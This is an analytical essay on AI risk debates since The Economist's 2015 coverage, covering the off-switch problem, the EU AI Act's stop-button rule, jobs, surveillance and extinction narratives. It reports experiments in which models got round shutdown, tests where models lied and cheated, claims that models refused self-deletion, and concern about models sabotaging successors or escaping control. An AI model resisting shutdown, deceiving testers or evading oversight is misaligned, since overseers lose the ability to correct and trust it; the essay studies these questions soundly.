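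Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be too hesitant to be useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her use of the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

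Critics have most strongly challenged the assumption that the robot is trying to serve the person at all. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a machine "a difficult open problem". *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a last-resort switch should work even if designers have made a critical error in the robot's beliefs or goals, and proposes a small, verified module that can override everything else. Soares and colleagues had already given an example of such an error, in which programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The machine is unsure what satisfies people but not whether satisfaction is the right goal, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better and resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

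### How hard the problem is in practice

All this shows that an off-switch can fail, but not that it is likely to fail when it matters most. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that people who fear an existential catastrophe have not shown that such a failure is likely. A machine may have many goals, including some respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that something is badly wrong, which should make the machine less confident about carrying on. Thorstad compares the machine with his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to.

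The experiments he reviews had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down.

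Thorstad reasonably concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and notes that nothing in the task was dangerous. His evidence is encouraging about the models tested, but newer models have since replaced them. His theoretical argument is weaker because it assumes a machine that cares what people want and takes their alarm seriously. The Off-Switch Game makes the same assumption, and a machine sure that its operators are mistaken would not behave like the dog.

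He and the researchers he criticises agree that safety can reduce performance, contrary to the leader's assurance about progress. One method he examines trains agents to be neutral about how long they run. In a small grid world, an agent could press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins. The neutral agent pressed it only about half the time, however many coins the longer run offered. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, which nobody has measured for the situations that worry people most.

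### The stop button in European law

The leader's remedy has since become law in the European Union, with the structure and enforcement that the blogger of May 2015 found missing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that employers use to choose between job applicants and some that the police use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

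The Act can require a working stop button, but engineers still have to know how to build one for a machine able to get around it. Even "a safe state" can be hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask what a machine should do if it is ordered to stop while putting up a building, since dropping the controls of heavy machinery could injure people nearby. These problems hardly matter for a system that sorts job applications, where engineers can already provide what Article 14 requires. The Act also requires companies to make overseers aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too much, which in the terms of the Off-Switch Game is an attempt to lower p.

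Even these duties, which were due to start in August 2026, do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The first date is more than 12 years after the leader called for an off-switch, so The Economist was too optimistic in thinking societies would find the planning easier than it seemed.

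Scrutiny, the leader's other proposal, is becoming harder as well. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that this also undermines legal accountability.

### The case for institutions now

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best current argument for relying on institutions, and it does not depend on AI resembling one. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. Such bottlenecks give societies time to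 adapt, and established institutions keep things stable in the meantime.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so nobody can count on every model being well designed or on keeping the dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They therefore want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The leader hoped to govern AI as societies govern armies. Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on making the rest of society harder to damage, which would help even if an off-switch failed. For example, when Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, better security on those systems could have kept the models out whatever they were trying to do.

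Their argument is weaker where an AI system can harm an organisation that has not adopted it. A hospital's slowness delays the benefits of a new drug, but it does not delay an intruder in the hospital's computers, and it may make the repairs take longer. They also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research, which would shorten the time available. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Unlike the leader, whose comparison implied that existing institutions are good enough, they say these institutions need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose.

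## The advice to worry about jobs first, and The Economist's later positions

Kapoor and colleagues want societies to prepare for many kinds of harm at once. In 2015 The Economist ranked the harms, putting white-collar unemployment and state surveillance first because the technology for both already existed or soon would. It thought a machine takeover would come later, if at all, and warned that such an extraordinary prospect could overshadow the debate about everything else. The briefing's closing advice, that readers should look to their own jobs, followed from this ranking.

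The ranking depended on forecasts that the near-term harms would arrive fairly soon and that the distant one would stay distant long enough for putting it second to do no damage.

### Translators and the 47%

The briefing gave interpreting as its example of a threatened trade. It also cited the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Their paper *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated how easily computers could take over 702 American occupations. Machine-learning specialists judged 70 of them by hand, and a statistical model used those judgments to score the rest from official descriptions of the skills each job needs. Occupations that scored above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

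That figure is a share of employment, not of kinds of job, and covers work that computers could technically do, perhaps within a decade or two. People often repeat it as a forecast that half of all jobs will vanish, but Frey and Osborne expressly declined to estimate how many jobs would actually go. Their model rated interpreters and translators, the briefing's example, at 38%, below its high-risk group.

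*Lost in Translation* (2025), by Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, tested that example by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Translators' employment grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster, by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra point of use. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translating jobs. Places where machine translation spread faster may differ in other ways that affect translators, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The period also ends just as chatbots were spreading, so the study mostly measures the effect of older software.

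The briefing was therefore right about the direction of the effect on jobs. But it described computers taking people's jobs, and most of the damage in these years was less noticeable because it consisted of vacancies that never opened.

The forecast is still hard to judge for the economy as a whole. More than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed a public warning about AI and work in July 2026, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about the net effect on jobs. Eight expected no change, five expected losses and three expected growth. Even if total employment stays the same, a great many office workers could lose their jobs and have to find others, which is roughly what the leader predicted. The Economist has since imagined a worse outcome. The Week's *Who’s afraid of AI?* quotes it on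 a future in which people become "uneconomical", like horses in the age of the car.

The surveillance forecast has proved more accurate. By mid-2016, five of six leading face-recognition programs matched or beat people at the task, and only DeepFace, the program the briefing had highlighted, still scored below them. In March 2026 The Economist's *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic* reported that American immigration officers were using AI to sift vast amounts of data and speed up deportations. Anthropic had just refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that the law had not caught up with what the technology could do.

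### 2016: why the fear was still "overblown"

The Economist returned to the idea of an AI takeover in a special report 13 months after the cover. This time it discussed Bostrom at some length and named the article after his paper-clip machine. Its conclusion had not changed. *Frankenstein’s paperclips* (2016) gave three technical reasons, which it attributed to AI researchers, for thinking the fear overblown.

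Andrew Ng said that intelligence is not the same as sentience or consciousness. Francesca Rossi, who worked on AI ethics at IBM, said that machines would not "one day wake up and change their minds" about what to do. Both statements may be true, but the machine Bostrom describes could be dangerous without being conscious or changing its mind.

The second reason is much better. In an "intelligence explosion", each AI designs a cleverer one, and each new version takes less time to build than the one before. Yet most computing problems take much longer to solve as they get bigger, and designing a mind is presumably harder than most.

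Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months and every new version works twice as fast as the last. If each redesign is also three times as hard as the one before, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress keeps slowing. If each is only one and a half times as hard, the second takes nine months, the third takes just under seven, and any number of redesigns would fit into 48 months. The researchers expected something like the first case, based on a reasonable analogy but no measurement.

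The third reason was that machines do not learn all the time. A company trains a system and then puts it to work, so a system in use does not keep getting cleverer by itself. That rules out one route to runaway improvement, but a company could still use each model to help build the next.

Ng also compared worrying about dangerous AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there, according to a Spanish summary of the article. The comparison assumes that people will notice the danger developing and have time to act, an assumption Chace objected to in the briefing.

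### 2023: worrying wisely again

ChatGPT reached 100m users within two months of its release in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter, which Musk signed, called for a six-month pause in building the most advanced systems. The Economist answered on 22 April with a leader, *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (2023), which took its headline from the 2015 phrase.

This time it cited a 2022 survey by AI Impacts of more than 700 machine-learning researchers, in which 48% saw at least a 10% chance that AI's effect would be "extremely bad (eg, human extinction)". A quarter put the chance at zero, and the median answer was 5%. These answers are hard to reconcile with the 2015 briefing's claim that insiders were mostly not fretting, though they came after seven years of rapid progress.

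The leader said such scenarios should not be dismissed, but gave reasons to discount them. They involved a great deal of guesswork, and many assumed that a rogue AI would have all the energy, money and computing power it needed, which people could deny it. The leader also said that experts tend to overstate the risks in their own field. The evidence for this is in a companion report, *How generative models could go wrong*, which describes a study in which the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median expert said 3.9% and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

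The Economist offered two explanations for this tenfold gap: people may go into AI because they already think it is momentous, and experts have less practice at telling small probabilities apart. Both explanations imply that the forecasters were closer to the truth, but the gap doesn't show that, since the forecasters might equally have missed something the experts knew. Even 0.38% is a large risk when it applies to nearly everyone alive.

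The companion report also set out Bostrom's paper-clip argument, which the 2015 articles had left out. It cited the economist Matt Clancy, who argued that only full automation of AI research would produce an intelligence explosion, because if people still have to do 10% of the work, that 10% delays the rest.

If machines do a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by at most 1/(1 − f). The limit is tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, so Clancy is right that people would still limit the pace of research. But a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year, and institutions that had planned for the decade would be in trouble even without an explosion.

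The leader's recommendations kept the 2015 ranking of dangers. The Economist called a pause an over-reaction and unenforceable. It said regulation was needed, "but for more mundane reasons than saving humanity", such as bias, privacy and intellectual property. It favoured inspections and requiring companies to disclose how they trained and monitored their systems. Governments could later add a dedicated regulator if necessary, and treaties like those on nuclear weapons "should plausible evidence emerge of existential risk". That condition made the ranking provisional, which it had hardly been in the 2015 briefing.

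### 2025: the inventors panic

In July 2025 The Economist put superintelligence on its summer cover. *Artificially incautious*, one of the issue's two long briefings, began by observing that it is unusual for a technology's inventors to be the ones panicking, and even odder for them to continue anyway, which reversed The Economist's observation of 2015. The newsletter that introduced the issue, *The economics of superintelligence*, described many AI pioneers as "privately nervous" and caught in a race that put speed before safety.

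The briefing also dropped the spreadsheet argument. It said that an AI able to carry out long and complex tasks in the real world "necessarily needs to have a sense of its own goals". It reported that, in carefully engineered tests, the strongest models would lie and cheat to reach their goals. It acknowledged that researchers usually had to provoke the behaviour and that Britain's AI Security Institute had criticised Anthropic's account of one experiment as overwrought. It also quoted LeCun, who still found the fears absurd.

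One finding in it is relevant to the tenfold gap of 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked biologists and professional forecasters when an AI might match a top team of human virologists on a test. The median biologist said 2030 and the median forecaster 2034. When the institute gave the test to OpenAI's o3, the model was already at that level. Forecasting what a model can do is easier than forecasting extinction, so one miss does not discredit the figure of 0.38%. But the forecasters underestimated AI's progress by more than the biologists did, whereas the 2023 leader had relied on forecasters being more accurate than specialists.

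### 2026: from misuse to loss of control

The Economist's tone changed most in March 2026, after the Pentagon turned against Anthropic for refusing to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The leader, *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic*, argued that the government's conduct made an AI disaster more likely. It described two kinds of danger. The first is that AI is too powerful a tool for the people who hold it. For example, Claude had helped hackers steal 150 gigabytes of taxpayer, voter and employee records from the Mexican government after they told it they were running a security test. The second is that models might stop obeying anyone.

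The evidence for the first group is much stronger. On the second, the leader goes further than the briefing in the same issue. The leader says that many models, when told to delete themselves, reason that they are in a test "and refuse to do so". The briefing, *Accelerate like hell* (2026), says only that they explain that the instructions are probably a test. It also reports Anthropic's admission that it relies so heavily on its own models to build new ones that it might not notice if a model drifted from its instructions or made its successors less obedient. Anthropic rated the risk of such sabotage very low, but others disagreed. The third technical reason given in 2016 had left this possibility open.

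In the leader, The Economist hoped at best for a small disaster that would frighten America and China into taking precautions. It also disclosed that Anthropic sponsors some of its video programmes. Readers may want to bear that in mind, although The Economist criticised Anthropic for weakening its safety policy.

A month later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company held back its general release. The Economist's first response, *Mythical monster* (2026), weighed the claimed danger as a business story. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been research director at OpenAI in 2019 when it called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and nothing dreadful happened when it was released. Anthropic had also run the Mythos tests itself and stood to gain from impressive results. Still, the article said of Amodei, "This time, he might be right." Mythos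 had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Google, a direct competitor, had also joined the project to repair the flaws, which it had little reason to do if the danger was just marketing.

*America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026), The Economist's leader of 16 April, called a laissez-faire approach "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise". It sketched a scheme in which vetted users would get powerful models early, and industry-led bodies would test and certify the models before general sale. It then acknowledged that the scheme would entrench the biggest companies, leave everyone else less protected, and do nothing about models that anyone can download. It also conceded that computing power is now a commodity, which makes it harder to accept the 2023 leader's view that people could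 keep it from a rogue AI.

Mythos was dangerous "in the wrong hands", so the scare was about people misusing it rather than about Hawking's autonomous machines. The leader also noted that seven in ten Americans expected AI to hurt job opportunities, "well before they have good evidence", and called the disruption to jobs a huge problem for which nobody had good answers. It dropped the 2015 ranking and said that cyber-attacks, biological hazards and unemployment all needed urgent attention, and that safety would eventually require co-operation with China.

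The Economist returned to loss of control in June. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "both tantalising and worrying". The article also appeared under a calmer headline, *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, so the question in the first headline is weak evidence of what The Economist believed. The article's opening fact is more useful. Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that Anthropic published in May, up from a "low single-digits" percentage before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. By Clancy's reckoning, automating four-fifths of a job speeds it up at most fivefold, and code is only part of AI research. Even so, this is a change from 2016, when AI building AI was a thought experiment.

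The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* (2026) reports that by September the heads of the largest American AI companies had backed a proposal by Amodei to slow down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted a mandatory "kill switch", much as The Economist's 2015 leader had. President Trump called the demand for guard-rails a "SICK conspiracy" that would benefit only China. The BBC's Zoe Kleinman thought the debate had gone well past "more mundane" warnings about job losses. The Economist had used similar wording in 2023 to make the opposite point.

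The Economist asked on its cover that week whether anyone could stop the AI arms race. Its post announcing the issue, reproduced in Mark (2026), *Economist cover*, said that AI "does not have to kill every human to bring about a catastrophe" and that people should take the model-makers' warnings seriously. It added that America would struggle to make AI safe while staying ahead of China. Two days earlier, The Economist had published an article headlined "Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be". *The end of the world is AI?*, an episode of its daily podcast, examined whether a pause was possible.

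In 2023 The Economist rejected a pause in AI development both as an over-reaction and as unenforceable. In September 2026 only the objection about enforcement was still prominent. Musk's view has shifted in a similar way. According to *Kill switch*, a Substack essay, he told The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots.

### Does talk of extinction distract?

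The worry about an overshadowed debate has outlasted the ranking that came with it, and is now expressed more sharply. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of human extinction. In his view, the story helps the companies by making their products sound immensely powerful and casting the people who build them as the only ones fit to guard them, while the companies escape questions about what they are already doing.

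The Economist's reporting lends this some support. In an April leader, it pointed out that a company can charge more for a dangerous model by restricting it to a few premium customers, and Anthropic planned to charge five times as much for Mythos as for its previous model. In its March briefing, it wrote that Amodei's fears about surveillance sounded "almost like a sales pitch". But a company can profit from a true warning, and the flaws Mythos found were real.

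Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, is more careful. He would take Anthropic's warning seriously but would not let it become an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. His version of the argument, which separates the truth of a warning from the policies people attach to it, is the one most worth keeping. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* starts from a similar position but reaches a harsher conclusion. The magazine argues that AI risks many other catastrophes whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies should have such power over the human future.

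The claim that one fear crowds out another can be tested, and the best-known test went against it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. Reading a few headlines is light exposure compared with the autumn of 2026, and a legislature's time is more limited than a reader's capacity for worry. But Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon involved both mass surveillance and uncontrolled weapons, and a government had to deal with the two together.
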